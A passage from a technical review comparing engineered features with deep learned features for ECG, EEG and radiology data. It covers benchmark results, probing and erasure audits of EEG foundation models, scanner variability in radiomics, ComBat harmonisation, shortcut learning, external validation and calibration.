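| Pre-trained network, last 9 blocks fine-tuned | 0.851 | 0.426 |

All the networks beat the engineered features, but each model had about 72,000 training recordings, so this was not a test with few labels. The networks could overtake the engineered features at any training set size below 72,000, or they could be ahead at every size. Also training the models on 200 and 2,000 recordings could have shown a crossover.

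The task itself may favour learned features. Cardiologists use ECGs mainly to find problems with rhythm, conduction and blood supply, and the standard measurements reflect that. They normally diagnose a leaking valve by ultrasound, so there is little established knowledge of its ECG signs from which to engineer features. The reactive tissue in the prostate study posed a similar problem.

The frozen pre-trained network did no better than the one trained from scratch, even though Do and colleagues had given it extra self-supervised training on the EchoNext tracings. With this many labels, a network can learn suitable features without pre-training. Pre-training helped only when training on the labels also adjusted the network's weights.

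The extra self-supervised training raised the AUC of the model with five fine-tuned blocks from 0.839 to 0.850 without additional labels. A hospital with 200 labelled patients often has thousands of unlabelled recordings from the same machines, so it could try the same step. Do and colleagues used all 72,000 tracings for this training, and the benefit might be smaller with fewer.

### Thirty pre-trained models for brain recordings

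An EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The signals are faint and noisy, and vary a lot between people and electrode layouts. In *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (September 2026), Chen, Peng and colleagues released EEG-Arena, which compares 30 pre-trained models with 25 others on 57 tasks, including identifying sleep stages, detecting disease and recognising which movement a person is imagining.

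The pre-trained models did better than the alternatives on most tasks. With 30 candidates, the top result on a task will sometimes be luck, but the leading pre-trained models also had better average ranks than the alternatives, which is harder to achieve by chance. Larger models were not consistently better. REVE-base, one of the strongest, outperformed its larger version.

Pre-training on more recordings from other sources improved results without any more labels for the task. Chen and colleagues pre-trained REVE-base on six amounts of data, from 600 to 30,000 hours of recordings, and kept everything else the same. With more data, its average score after fine-tuning rose by 6.7 percentage points when the test recordings came from people in the training set, and by 4.2 points when they came from new people.

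Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of pre-training by fine-tuning ten of the models twice each, once from pre-trained weights and once from random ones. Pre-training raised the average score by only 0.4 percentage points with 2% of the labelled data, but by 8.2 points with all of it. All ten models benefited from pre-training once they had at least a quarter of the labels.

This suggests that pre-training helps least when labels are scarcest, which would limit its value for small studies. Chen and colleagues think that a network needs a certain number of labels before it can adapt what it learned in pre-training to a specific task. But they fine-tuned every weight in these comparisons, which is difficult with so few labels. A frozen network with a small head might have gained more at 2%, but the experiment did not test one.

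### Why the ECG and EEG results seem to disagree

On ECGs, pre-training helped most when labels were few, but on EEGs that was when it helped least. This is partly because the benchmarks measure different things. *Benchmarking ECG FMs* measures how many labels two models need to reach the same score, while EEG-Arena measures the difference between two models' scores given the same labels.

These can differ. Suppose a pre-trained network always needs a quarter as many labels as the same network trained from scratch.

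| Labels | From scratch | Pre-trained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| 400 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| 1,600 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 6,400 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.03 |

The saving in labels is the same in every row, but the gap in scores grows and then shrinks, because both versions are close to guessing with very few labels and approach their best possible scores with very many. A benchmark that covered only the first two rows would show pre-training helping more as labels increase, and one that covered only the last two would show it helping less.

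CardioLoom's results fit the lower half of this table. Yu and colleagues measured gaps in scores, as EEG-Arena does, and found that the gaps shrank as the number of labels increased, but their smallest training set had thousands of recordings. EEG-Arena's smallest training sets may belong in the upper half, where neither version has learned much yet, which would reconcile the two sets of results. Another possible explanation is that ECG reports include the diagnoses that CardioLoom later has to predict, whereas EEG pre-training may provide little that is specific to a task such as recognising imagined movements.

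EEG-Arena also provides little evidence about engineered features. Of its 25 comparison models, 24 are deep networks. The only traditional one appears to be YASA, a program for identifying sleep stages, so most of the 57 tasks have no engineered model for comparison.

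## What deep models learn from heart and brain recordings

Test scores alone do not explain why a network beats engineered features or fails to. A network trained on heart tracings may mostly relearn heart rate and wave widths, which a standard program can measure without any labels. It may instead rely on signs that nobody has described, in which case engineered features cannot replace what it learned. Researchers can partly distinguish these cases by examining the numbers inside the trained network.

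### Three tests on brain-recording models

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (May 2026) audits three pre-trained networks, CSBrain, CBraMod and LaBraM, on five tasks: detecting depression, detecting stress, detecting seizures, identifying sleep stages, and sorting recordings into seizure-related types (a dataset called TUSL). It compares the networks with 63 engineered features from decades of EEG research, making 945 combinations of network, task and feature. The simplest feature is the signal's power in one frequency band, such as the alpha band from 8 to 13 cycles per second. Others measure how irregular the signal is or how closely the signals from two electrodes follow each other.

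The researchers first tested whether each network encodes a feature. Each network has 12 blocks of layers, and the researchers averaged each block's output into 200 numbers, called activations. They then trained a linear regression to predict the feature from the activations. A feature counted as encoded if the regression explained at least 4% of its variation and clearly beat a regression trained on shuffled values. This threshold is low, but the regressions typically explained 70% to 85% of the variation in band powers and related features.

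A network can encode a feature without using it, so the second test erases the feature and measures how much the score falls. Suppose a block had only two activations, 2 and 1 above their averages, and alpha power rose along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The recording's position along that direction is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component in the alpha direction. The researchers passed the altered activations through the rest of the network. They counted the feature as used if the score fell significantly and fell more than when they removed random directions.

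For the third test, they trained a logistic regression on only the features that a network used, and calculated how much of the network's advantage it recovered:

share recovered = (score of features − score of noise) / (score of network − score of noise)

The noise score comes from training the same classifier on random numbers, so it is close to chance. For CSBrain on depression, the share is (0.984 − 0.477) / (0.998 − 0.477), or 97%.

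### Encoded, used and recovered

The networks encoded the feature in 847 of the 945 combinations of feature, network and task (89.6%) and used it in 648 (68.6%). All three networks used 50 of the 63 features on at least two tasks. On average, the features a network used recovered 79.3% of its advantage over noise.

The table shows results averaged over the three networks. The scores are AUCs for depression, seizures and stress, and class-averaged F1 for sleep and TUSL.

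| Task | Training segments | Networks | Features they used | All 63 features | Five band powers | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 4,891 | 0.990 | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.981 | 99% |
| Sleep stages | 71,180 | 0.783 | 0.748 | 0.752 | 0.661 | 94% |
| Seizures | 29,671 | 0.921 | 0.840 | 0.843 | 0.881 | 81% |
| TUSL | 109 | 0.799 | 0.615 | 0.630 | 0.693 | 66% |
| Stress | 1,343 | 0.826 | 0.687 | 0.706 | 0.686 | 56% |

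The recovered shares are measured relative to chance, which makes the features look closer to the networks than they are. For seizures, features that recover 81% of the network's gain over chance still have an AUC 0.08 lower, a gap nearly twice the median in the 69 radiomics comparisons.

The 68.6% figure is probably too high. Erasing any one of at least five quite different features cut LaBraM's TUSL score by about 0.53, to 0.17. A model that gave every recording the same label would score about the same on this three-label task. It is more likely that each erasure broke something the whole network depends on than that LaBraM depends totally on five separate features.

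Removing random directions is also a weak control. Activations tend to vary a lot along the directions linked to a feature, so removing those directions does more damage than removing random ones, whatever the feature. The researchers ran a stricter control, erasing directions fitted to shuffled feature values, but they did not require a feature to pass it to count as used.

On the seizure task, LaBraM supposedly used all 63 features, with typical losses of only 0.02 to 0.03. The significance tests resampled short segments as if they were independent, but the segments came from 14 people. Resampling people instead would have given wider confidence intervals and probably confirmed fewer features.

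### Recovery afterwards and choice beforehand

The audit does not test whether a clinic with 100 labelled patients could skip the network and use the features, as the depression result might suggest. The researchers identified the useful features by damaging a trained network and measuring its errors on the test labels. A clinic starting with only a few labels has neither the trained network nor the test results. The researchers then scored the logistic regression on the same test recordings, which is a form of the leak that inflates radiomics results. The leak seems to have had little effect here, since the chosen features performed no better than all 63.

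The size of the training sets matters more. With thousands of labelled segments, the recovered share mostly reflects approximation error, while a small study also has to cope with estimation error. (As with the slices in the spleen study, the segments come from far fewer people.)

TUSL has only 109 training segments, and some of the unrecovered advantage on it is probably due to overfitting. Summarising each of the 63 features across electrodes produced 328 columns, three times the number of training segments, and the classifier had almost no penalty on large coefficients. The five band powers, which make only 30 columns, scored 0.693, compared with 0.630 for the full list. The researchers mention small samples as one possible reason for such gaps, along with undescribed signs and combinations of features that a linear classifier cannot represent.

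A short list of features chosen in advance can work well, but it is hard to know which list to choose, and each experiment to find out uses labels. The five band powers scored higher than the full list on TUSL and seizures but 0.09 lower on sleep. *EEG-PRISM* (2026) notes more generally that neuroscience motivates engineered EEG features, but finding the right ones for a task takes extensive experimentation.

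The engineered features did not outperform the networks on TUSL either. With their pre-trained weights frozen, the networks scored between 0.700 and 0.932, and even the weakest matched the five band powers. The test set had only 105 segments, but the result does not support the idea that engineered features are the safer choice for a dataset of this size.

### Information that a classifier ignores

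Avramidis, Tashev and Emmanouilidou (2026), in *Probing Spatial and Spectral Grounding in EEG Foundation Models*, tested the same three networks and two others using scrambled copies of the recordings, which kept roughly the same power at each frequency but lost the shapes of the waves. Classifiers trained on the activations of CSBrain and CBraMod were no better at spotting the scrambled copies than a classifier given only the power at each frequency. For these two networks, engineered power measures may cover most of what the activations contain. LaBraM and a network called REVE retained information about wave shape.

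LaBraM retained that information, but its seizure predictions did not depend on it. Avramidis and colleagues added three kinds of signal to seizure-free recordings and measured how much the predicted probability of a seizure changed.

| Model | Seizure-like rhythm | Spikes and slow waves | Noise of equal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVE | +0.11 | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| LaBraM | +0.13 | +0.06 | +0.12 |
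| Power at each frequency only | +0.12 | +0.10 | +0.08 |

LaBraM reacted to noise about as strongly as to seizure patterns, and the engineered power measures had a similar weakness. REVE was the only network that clearly separated the two. The test used recordings from only four people. It also used simple classifiers on frozen networks, so fine-tuned versions might behave differently.

### Earlier work on heart tracings

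Attia, Lerman and Friedman had asked the same question about ECGs several years earlier, in *Deep neural networks learn by using human-selected electrocardiogram features and novel features* (2021). They studied two networks that estimate a person's age and sex. They computed 245 standard measurements from each of 100,000 ECGs and trained simpler models to predict the networks' outputs from those measurements.

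| Network | Variation in output explained, linear model | Variation in output explained, small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 57% | 70% |
| Sex | 49% | 69% |

(The study's discussion swaps the two figures in the last column.)

So the known measurements account for most of what these networks do, especially when a model can combine them in non-linear ways. Attia and colleagues give three possible reasons for the remaining 30%: the networks detected signs that people have not described, the standard definitions are too imprecise, or the networks learned false associations from their training data. Only the first would be a medical discovery. The list of measurements may also have been incomplete, because it described an averaged heartbeat and so left out most of the variation between beats, which other engineered features do measure.

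The age network also encoded information with no obvious use for predicting age. A linear model could recover heart rate from the network's learned features with an R² of 0.84, although heart rate had almost no relation to age in these patients. The later EEG audit was an attempt to measure this difference between what a network encodes and what it uses.

Beer, Eini-Porat and colleagues (2020), in *Using deep networks for scientific discovery in physiological signals*, tried to make a network learn features that captured something new. They trained it to detect atrial fibrillation in 8,482 short ECGs, with a penalty that grew when its learned features were statistically related to a chosen set of engineered ones. They used two such sets. One had eight features describing the timing of heartbeats, which becomes irregular in atrial fibrillation. The other had seven describing the P wave, a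 small bump before each beat that usually disappears in atrial fibrillation.

| Engineered features barred | Accuracy of the learned features alone |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| Beat timing | 57% |
| P wave | 58% |
| Both | 52% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the network learned almost nothing useful that was independent of the known signs. The 15 engineered features alone reached 95.5%. Beer and colleagues concluded that networks probably relearn what cardiologists already knew. That fits Zvuloni and colleagues' finding that adding engineered features to a network brought no gain.

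However, the experiment could not have detected every new sign. Any sign that identifies atrial fibrillation well must be correlated with other signs that also do so, and the penalty rules out anything correlated with the barred features. With only beat timing barred (second row of the table), the network could in principle have used the P wave, whose features alone reach 87%, but it reached only 57%. The penalty would have suppressed a new and equally good sign in the same way.

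The same method gave a very different result for sleep, where the task was to distinguish REM sleep, the stage with rapid eye movements, from other sleep using an EEG. Barring four band powers barely changed the accuracy of the learned features, which went from 90.5% to 90.3%, while the band powers alone reached only 69.5%. The network seems to have picked up traces of eye movements in the EEG. Sleep specialists already use eye movements to define REM sleep, so the sign was new only compared with the four band powers, and an engineer could have added it. Whether a network appears to have discovered something therefore depends heavily on how good the engineered features are. In the EEG audit, too, going from five band powers to 63 features closed about three-quarters of the gap to the networks on sleep stages.

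### Are engineered features easier to interpret?

Another common argument for engineered features is that doctors can understand them, which is true of tumour volume. A radiologist can see roughly how large a tumour is, notice if the software has measured it wrongly, and explain why a larger one might be more advanced. Circularity was also easy to understand in the spleen study, where the team could trace false alarms to jagged outlines.

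This is much less true of a standard radiomics feature called Wavelet-HLH_glrlm_RunVariance. Software first filters the scan, keeping rapid changes in brightness along two axes and smoothing along the third. It then finds runs, which are unbroken lines of points with the same grey level, and calculates how much their lengths vary. The row 3 3 3 1 2 2 has runs of length 3, 1 and 2, so their average is 2 and their variance is 0.67. Every step is explicit, so anyone with the same scan, outline and settings can repeat the calculation. But a doctor can't check the value by looking at the scan, and nothing in the formula explains why it should predict whether a cancer will return.

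A published formula makes a feature reproducible, but not necessarily meaningful. Even when the features are meaningful, a random forest that combines a hundred of them can be hard to interpret. Any explanation of the model may also be unstable, because feature selection is unreliable in small cohorts.

Learned features are usually even harder to interpret. Duan (2026), in *ECG-InterpBench*, used sparse autoencoders to examine six pre-trained ECG networks. A sparse autoencoder converts a network's activations into a long list of new features, only a few of which are active for any one recording, in the hope that each will have a single meaning. For each of 49 clinical measurements, Duan picked the best-matching feature on training patients and tested the match on new ones. The average correlation was only 0.27 to 0.35, depending on the network. In a separate check, the best match among random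 directions was just 0.03 to 0.09 lower. Some measurements, such as heart rate, matched much better, but most were spread across many learned features.

Researchers can sometimes turn a learned feature into an engineered one. *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis* describes a network that predicts sex from an ECG, which cardiologists cannot do with confidence. Maps of the parts of the tracing that influenced the network highlighted the downward slope of the R wave, the tall spike in each heartbeat. Adding measurements of that slope to a simple regression significantly improved its predictions, although the network remained more accurate. Another hospital can now measure the slope without labelling data and training a network to find it.

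## Tests at other hospitals

A model built on a feature may not work at another hospital, even if that hospital can measure the feature. Most published comparisons rely on internal validation, which tests a model on held-out patients from the same hospital. External validation tests it on patients from a different hospital and often reveals a distribution shift, which is a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on.

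### What differs between hospitals

Hospitals differ in their scanners, settings and patients. A CT scanner's reconstruction kernel, the filter that turns raw measurements into an image, can make the image sharper and noisier or smoother. One hospital may scan in slices 1.25 mm thick and another in slices of 2.5 mm. A specialist centre also sees more advanced disease than a district hospital.

Hospitals may also define the same label differently. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* reports an experiment on two Chinese datasets. The second hospital based its diagnoses on tests for the pathogen as well as imaging and clinical findings. One network's average F1 was 0.19 lower on the second dataset, and its F1 for viral pneumonia was 0.32 lower. The researchers call the good results on the first dataset spurious. But stricter labels may be harder to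 predict from an X-ray, and the hospitals probably differed in other ways.

Data can shift even within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a network that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*. Its AUC was 0.76 on the dataset used to develop it and 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution, whose collection period ended 11 months later.

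A small single-site dataset cannot show most of these problems, because the conditions that differ between hospitals are constant within it. If all 100 patients were scanned on one machine, no analysis of their data can show whether a texture value would be 5% or 50% higher on another. Cross-validation doesn't help, since every fold comes from the same scanner. Adding 10,000 more patients from that scanner would reduce the estimation error but still not show how the value changes on a different one. The 19 test patients in the spleen study came from the same collection as the training patients, so the AUC of 0.91 does not measure how well the model would perform at other hospitals.

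### Milliseconds and grey levels

The time between two heartbeats should carry over well to recordings from other hospitals. Software finds the R waves in a heart tracing and divides the number of samples between them by the sampling rate. At 500 samples per second, R waves 400 samples apart are 800 milliseconds apart. A machine that takes 250 samples per second records 200 samples between the same two beats, which is still 800 milliseconds. Doubling the height of every wave doesn't change the interval either.

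In *Benchmarking Approaches*, Bickmann, Plagwitz and Varghese (2024) argue that ECG features are less sensitive to the recording device than raw tracings are. On the same recordings, boosted trees with engineered features had a balanced accuracy (the average share of correct answers across the diagnoses) of 0.709, against 0.644 for a neural network. But all the recordings came from one dataset, so the comparison does not test the argument about devices. More than half of the recordings had no computed features, possibly because the software could not locate the waves in the tracing. A model that needs those features can't make a prediction for such patients.

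Texture values depend much more on how a hospital makes and processes its images. Before computing texture, software sorts brightness values into bins, a step that *Radiomics and the Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative (IBSI)* calls discretisation. If the bins start at 40 and are 10 units wide, four neighbouring pixels with brightness values of 40, 48, 52 and 60 get bin numbers 1, 1, 2 and 3. If the bins are 20 units wide, the same pixels get 1, 1, 1 and 2. The texture contrast formula uses these bin numbers instead of the original brightness values, so its result depends on the bin width.

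| Bin width | Bin numbers | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8, 9, 10, 12 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 4, 4, 5, 6 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0.33 |

Values for the same tissue vary sixfold. Pixel size also affects the values. The checkerboard described earlier has a contrast of 1, but a scanner with pixels twice as wide would average each block of four squares into the same grey, reducing the contrast to 0.

The person who draws the outline also influences the result. If one radiologist outlines a round tumour as 20 mm across and another draws the edge 1 mm further out all round, the volume rises by a third, because 1.1³ is 1.33. Shape features are therefore sensitive to a change of radiologist, though they are fairly robust to a change of scanner. Neha and Shukla rate brightness statistics and shape as the most stable features and those computed after filtering the image as the least stable. They also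 warn that slight changes to an outline can substantially alter both shape and filtered texture.

Small lesions are affected most, because a larger share of their volume lies near the edge. *Evaluating the Impact of Partial Volume Correction on FDG PET Radiomics Reproducibility* (2025) found significantly lower reproducibility for lesions under 3 mL, the volume of a sphere about 18 mm across.

### How reproducible radiomics features are

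Scanning the same object on several machines isolates the effect of the machines. In *Evaluating consistency of radiomic features derived from CT images*, Tu, Choi and colleagues (2026) built a test object, or phantom, from lung-like foam and a vial of water for about 25 Canadian dollars. They scanned it on eight CT machines at six cancer centres in British Columbia and computed 61 features each for the foam and the water.

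For each feature, they calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across scanners divided by the mean. On average, 52.5% of the features varied by at most 10%, and 33.6% varied by more than 20%. All the shape features except orientation were consistent, but many texture features were not.

Tu and colleagues also report excellent agreement between the scanners overall, with correlations above 0.94 and no significant differences. This is much less reassuring than it sounds. Typical feature values ranged from about 0.1 to about a million, so scanners that disagreed by 30% on every feature could still correlate almost perfectly.

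The phantom results could understate how stable the features are in real patients, because water and foam have little texture of their own and noise makes up much of what the texture formulas measure. They could also overstate it, since all eight scanners came from the same manufacturer. *Emerging role of quantitative imaging (radiomics) and artificial intelligence in precision oncology* cites an earlier study by the same researchers in which only 10% of CT features were both repeatable and reproducible. The share of features counted as stable depends on the scanners and on how strict the definition is.

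Different programs used to compute different values for the same feature, even from the same image. The Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative (IBSI), an international collaboration that began in 2016, aimed to fix this. *Understanding Sources of Variation to Improve the Reproducibility of Radiomics* describes how 25 teams computed 169 common features with their own software, compared results, and corrected their definitions and code over several rounds. At first, fewer than three teams agreed on the value of 76.8% of the features for a simple digital phantom. By the end, at least six teams agreed on 95.1% of them. For a lung CT scan with more processing steps, the final figure was 90.6%.

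IBSI gives researchers confidence that two programs will compute the same number from the same image, outline and settings. However, *Radiomics and deep learning for immune checkpoint inhibitor outcomes* points out that standard definitions do not remove the effects of different scanners.

### Correcting for the scanner with ComBat

ComBat, a method from genetics, is designed to remove scanner effects after the features are computed. For each feature, it shifts and rescales the values from each scanner so that their averages and spreads match. Suppose a texture feature has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 on scanner A, and a mean of 130 and a standard deviation of 20 on scanner B. A value of 150 on scanner B is one standard deviation above that scanner's mean, so its equivalent on scanner A is 110. ComBat also pools information across features, which makes the estimates more stable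 when a scanner has few patients.

The correction assumes that the scanners were used on similar patients. If scanner B belongs to a cancer centre whose patients have more advanced tumours, part of the difference between the means comes from the disease, and ComBat may remove that part as well. Researchers can specify which patient characteristics ComBat should account for so that their effects are preserved, but only if they have recorded those characteristics.

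ComBat can remove much of the scanner effect without improving predictions. In *Automated Batch-Variable Selection for ComBat-Based Radiomic Harmonization*, Lozano-Montoya, Urbanos and colleagues (2026) tested a version of ComBat that chooses which scanner settings to correct for and makes no correction when their effect is negligible. They measured the effect by checking whether patients with similar features tended to share scanner settings. On CT scans of 422 patients with lung cancer, correcting for the reconstruction kernel alone reduced this measure from 0.276 to 0.032, where 0 means no detectable effect. On breast MRI scans from 980 patients, the measure fell from 0.680 to 0.325.

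The table shows what happened to the AUC. The last three rows are external tests of the breast cancer model.

| Task | Uncorrected | Corrected | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer stage | 0.734 | 0.721 | −0.054 to 0.028 |
| Two-year lung cancer survival | 0.594 | 0.584 | −0.064 to 0.045 |
| Breast cancer response | 0.697 | 0.680 | −0.042 to 0.007 |
| Breast cancer response, Duke | 0.649 | 0.652 | −0.033 to 0.039 |
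| Breast cancer response, ISPY1 | 0.677 | 0.687 | −0.042 to 0.061 |
| Breast cancer response, NACT | 0.585 | 0.605 | −0.062 to 0.111 |

The corrected model did slightly better in all three external cohorts and slightly worse in all three internal tests, but none of the changes was significant. Lozano-Montoya and colleagues suggest several reasons. The final models used only 3 to 11 radiomics features, and the scanner effects may have been only weakly related to the outcomes. A correction fitted to the training hospitals also cannot remove differences specific to a new one. To do that, ComBat needs a representative group of patients from the new hospital, which a small centre may not have.

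Other evidence on ComBat is mixed. *Harmonizing CT scanner acquisition variability in an anthropomorphic phantom* favours it, but a phantom has no disease, so the study could not test whether ComBat also removes signs of disease. *Category-ComBat with distribution coefficient* found that ordinary ComBat aligned two manufacturers' scanners but made the features worse at telling categories apart. The paper proposes a variant meant to avoid this loss, and that variant removed significant scanner differences from 88 of 93 features.

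### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A network that learns from raw images can use anything in them that predicts the label, including shortcuts, which are patterns that work in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease. For example, X-rays often carry a marker or lettering in a style specific to one hospital, and the hospital may predict the diagnosis.

Suppose a team pools 1,000 X-rays from hospital A, where 30% show pneumonia, with 1,000 from hospital B, where 1% do. A model that identifies only the hospital, and ranks every image from A above every image from B, has an AUC of 0.78 on the pooled data but 0.5 within either hospital. Splitting the pooled images at random into training and test sets would not reveal the problem.

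Two studies made this concern widely known. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems and found that performance varied between them. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; journal version 2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, showed that COVID-19 networks relied on confounding factors and failed at new hospitals. They blamed how researchers had assembled the data. When most infected patients come from one source and most uninfected patients from another, a network can use any difference between the sources to tell the two groups apart.

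DeGrave and colleagues add that good results on external data do not prove a network is detecting the disease itself, because some shortcuts exist at many hospitals. For example, staff often X-ray very sick patients in bed with a portable machine, so signs of the machine in the image could predict severe illness almost anywhere. A network that relied on them would pass an external test and still miss a sick patient who walked into the X-ray department.

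Recent work therefore examines the networks as well as their scores. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) tests how useful models trained on X-rays and text are, and how much they reveal about the source of an image. *RoentMod* (2025) uses a generative model to edit chest X-rays. If adding a sign of one disease to an image raises the predicted risk of an unrelated disease, the network is probably using a shortcut.

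Engineered features prevent some shortcuts, because lettering in the corner of an image cannot affect a formula applied inside a tumour outline. Feature values can still depend on the scanner, though. The radiomics features in the ComBat study clearly carried information about scanner settings before correction. If sicker patients tend to be scanned on one machine, a procedure that picks the most predictive of 1,000 texture features may well pick those that identify the machine.

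### A gastric cancer model at a second hospital

*Deep learning nomogram for predicting neoadjuvant chemotherapy response* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used CT scans to predict whether gastric cancer would respond well to chemotherapy before surgery, and engineered features did badly. The engineered model started with 4,767 standard radiomics features and kept nine. The deep model started with 3,840 features from a network pre-trained on everyday photographs and kept three.

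| Patients | Engineered features, AUC | Learned features, AUC | P-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 157, training | 0.715 | 0.809 | 0.028 |
| 68, same hospital | 0.559 | 0.786 | 0.010 |
| 97, second hospital | 0.536 (0.432–0.638) | 0.731 (0.632–0.816) | 0.051 |

The external difference had a P-value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Missing the threshold should matter little here, because the estimated gap of 0.195 is large and a P-value of 0.051 is practically the same evidence as one of 0.049.

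The table does not show that engineered features transfer poorly between hospitals. The engineered model's AUC fell by 0.179 in total, but 0.156 of that fall had already occurred among new patients at the same hospital, which overfitting explains better than distribution shift does. Moving to the second hospital lowered the AUC by only another 0.023, but by then the model was close to guessing and its AUC had little room to fall. The deep model's AUC fell by 0.055 in the move, which is less than one standard error given the size of the test sets.

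The deep model more likely held up much better because its features contained more information about the response than because of differences in the search. Searching thousands of candidates with 157 patients probably contributed to the overfitting, but the deep model went through a similar search. The engineered features were standard radiomics features not designed for the task, as in the 69-study review, where the deep models' advantage shrank in external validation but did not disappear. In the lung CT benchmark, no approach was consistently best across the two cohorts.

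### Simple EEG models under clinical shift

Simple models did better on brain recordings. *EEG-Bench* (Kastrati, Bürki and colleagues, 2025) compared two simple classifiers with three pre-trained networks on 11 clinical tasks. The classifiers used engineered features such as band powers and measures of irregularity, and the networks were fine-tuned on each task. The table shows balanced accuracy for the best model of each kind on some of the tasks.

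| Task | Test recordings | Best simple model | Best pre-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal recording | 276 | 0.722 | 0.838 |
| Epilepsy | 389 | 0.531 | 0.740 |
| Parkinson's disease, new dataset | 39 | 0.654 | 0.673 |
| Obsessive–compulsive disorder | 11 | 0.717 | 0.740 |
| Mild brain injury | 28 | 0.813 | 0.740 |
| Schizophrenia | 13 | 0.679 | 0.545 |

A pre-trained network came first in seven of the 11 tasks and a simple model in the other four. Kastrati and colleagues conclude that simple models often remain competitive, particularly under clinical distribution shift. The claim that they often remain competitive is reasonable, although their clearest wins on diagnosis were on test sets of 13 and 28 recordings.

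The part about shift has much less support, because only the third row tests the models on a dataset they were not trained on. The best network led by 0.019 in balanced accuracy on that dataset, which is equivalent to getting one more of the 26 recordings from people with Parkinson's disease right (1/52).

Sleep staging gave the most lopsided result. A simple model scored 0.671 and the best network scored 0.192, where guessing would give 0.167. The sleep recordings used electrode positions that two of the networks had not been trained on, so the researchers had to assign them to arbitrary inputs. Band power is defined the same way at any electrode, which is an advantage when equipment changes. But LaBraM, the best of the three networks here, was also in the EEG audit described earlier, where the networks did well on a different sleep dataset. The failure is therefore more likely to reflect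 this particular set-up than a general inability to recognise sleep.

*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) proposes checks for other explanations of a network's apparent success. A negative control is a test that should fail if the claim is true. One check compares the network with a copy that has random weights, as Lewis and colleagues did for heart tracings. Another shuffles the diagnoses, which should reduce the AUC to about 0.5. A third compares the network with stronger engineered features, in case the original ones were too easy to beat.

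Zare applied the protocol to five pre-trained networks. The hardest test used 1,187 recordings from a hospital in Seoul, labelled as normal, mild impairment or dementia. Simple engineered features reached an AUC of 0.734, compared with 0.527 to 0.677 for the five networks. One network, REVE, did better with random weights (0.667) than with its pre-trained weights (0.570).

The networks were far better at recognising which dataset a recording came from. A simple classifier trained on their activations distinguished the Seoul recordings from those of another dementia study with an AUC of 1.000 for all five networks. Shuffling the dataset labels lowered the AUC to about 0.5, so the classifier was not just memorising. Part of the separation was easy because Zare had prepared the two datasets differently, but giving the signals the same frequency range and scale lowered REVE's AUC only to 0.999.

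The result shows that the networks encode which dataset a patient came from and could use this as a shortcut to predict disease, but not that they do. The shortcut becomes dangerous when a team pools datasets with different shares of sick patients. Zare reports this test only for the networks, but the engineered features might also identify the dataset.

Zare trained and tested every classifier in the Seoul experiment on recordings from Seoul, so this also was not external validation in the usual sense. It shows that pre-training did not transfer well to a new population, at least with frozen weights. REVE did beat the strongest engineered features on seizure detection (0.793 against 0.739), but with only 23 patients, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.004 to 0.112.

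### Calibration

A model can rank patients well at a new hospital and still predict their risks wrongly. If a model is calibrated, about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. AUC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the ranking, which stays the same if every predicted risk is halved.

*Before the Clinic* (2025) points out that calibration matters because doctors act on thresholds. Suppose a hospital treats everyone with a risk of at least 20%. If the model assigns 25% to 1,000 patients whose true risk is 10%, all of them get the treatment and risk its side effects, although 900 would have been fine without it. If it assigns 10% to 1,000 patients whose true risk is 25%, none of them get the treatment, and 250 have the outcome that it might have prevented.

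A change in patient mix is enough to cause such errors. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) describes an extreme case. The researchers trained models for chronic kidney disease on a public dataset in which 62.5% of patients had the disease. The AUC on 61 test patients was 1.00. On records from a different source, where 23.7% had the disease, the best model's AUC was 0.579, and its calibration error (the average gap between predicted and observed risk) was 0.680.

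The difference in prevalence can explain only part of this, though the researchers considered it the main cause. Since the predictions were too high throughout, a gap of 0.680 implies an average predicted risk of about 92%. A model that predicted the training average of 62.5% for everyone would have been off by only 0.39. Missing data probably caused much of the remaining error. Seven of the model's 24 inputs were not routinely recorded in the new data, so the researchers filled them in with typical values from the training set.

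If only the prevalence has changed, a hospital can correct each patient's predicted odds by multiplying them by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old ones. Odds are the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it. In the kidney example, the ratio is (0.237/0.763) / (0.625/0.375), or 0.186. A predicted risk of 50% has odds of 1, so the corrected odds are 0.186 and the corrected risk is 0.186/1.186, or about 16%.

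When more has changed, a hospital can recalibrate the model on its own labelled patients. The usual method fits an intercept, which moves all the risks up or down, and a slope, which makes them more or less extreme. Estimating these two numbers takes far fewer labels than training a new model. Recalibration does not improve the ranking of patients, so a model with an AUC of 0.579 would still rank them poorly.

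Getting the average right is the easiest part of calibration. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) defines four levels for a simulation in which the researchers know every patient's true risk:

| Level | Added requirement |
|---|---|
| Mean | Average predicted risk within 1 percentage point of the true average |
| Weak | Intercept within 0.1 of 0 and slope within 0.1 of 1 |
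| Moderate | Average calibration gap of at most 1.5 points |
| Strong | Calibration gap of at most 3 points for 90% of patients |

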